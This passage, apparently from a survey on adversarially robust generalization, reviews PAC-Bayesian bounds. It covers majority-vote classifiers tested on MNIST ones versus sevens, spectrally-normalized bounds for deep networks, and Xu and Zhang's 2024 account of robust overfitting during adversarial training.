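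The learned vote was tested on distinguishing ones from sevens in MNIST, with Euclidean perturbations of length up to 1. Its error was 2.1% when the perturbations were made against the prior vote. The bound for this case was 6.5%, which is informative, unlike most bounds for deep networks. Attacking the learned vote directly raised the error to 2.8%. This is still below 6.5%, but the theorem does not guarantee that the bound holds for direct attacks. Extending the guarantee to them requires a total variation term that is often too large for the result to be useful.

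Viallard and colleagues also count an error if any of the 100 perturbations makes the vote wrong. By this measure, the error was 2.5% and the bound was 14.3%. This bound includes a penalty when different trees have different worst perturbations. When the trees output real numbers instead of labels, the penalty raised the bound to 139%.

For deep networks, *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) uses a version of the theory that adds random noise to the trained weights. If the noise changes the network's output only slightly, a bound for the noisy network gives a margin bound for the original network. By the inequality for suprema, this carries over to worst-case margins as long as the output changes little at every input the adversary can reach, even when the two networks have different worst points.

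Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, apply PAC-Bayes to successive stages of adversarial training. They model the weights at each stage as a Gaussian distribution and track its mean and spread. In their account, a learning-rate cut first narrows the distribution, which reduces the loss due to random variation in the weights. The curvature of the loss then keeps increasing and eventually outweighs the benefit.

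Xu and Zhang's bound, which includes a curvature term, fits the timing of robust overfitting better than a bound that grows with the sum of step sizes. But when they estimate the curvature, they ignore how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The curvature term also comes from the average training loss over the Gaussian distribution, not from the difference between training and test loss, so a rise in that term does not explain why test error increases while training error keeps falling.
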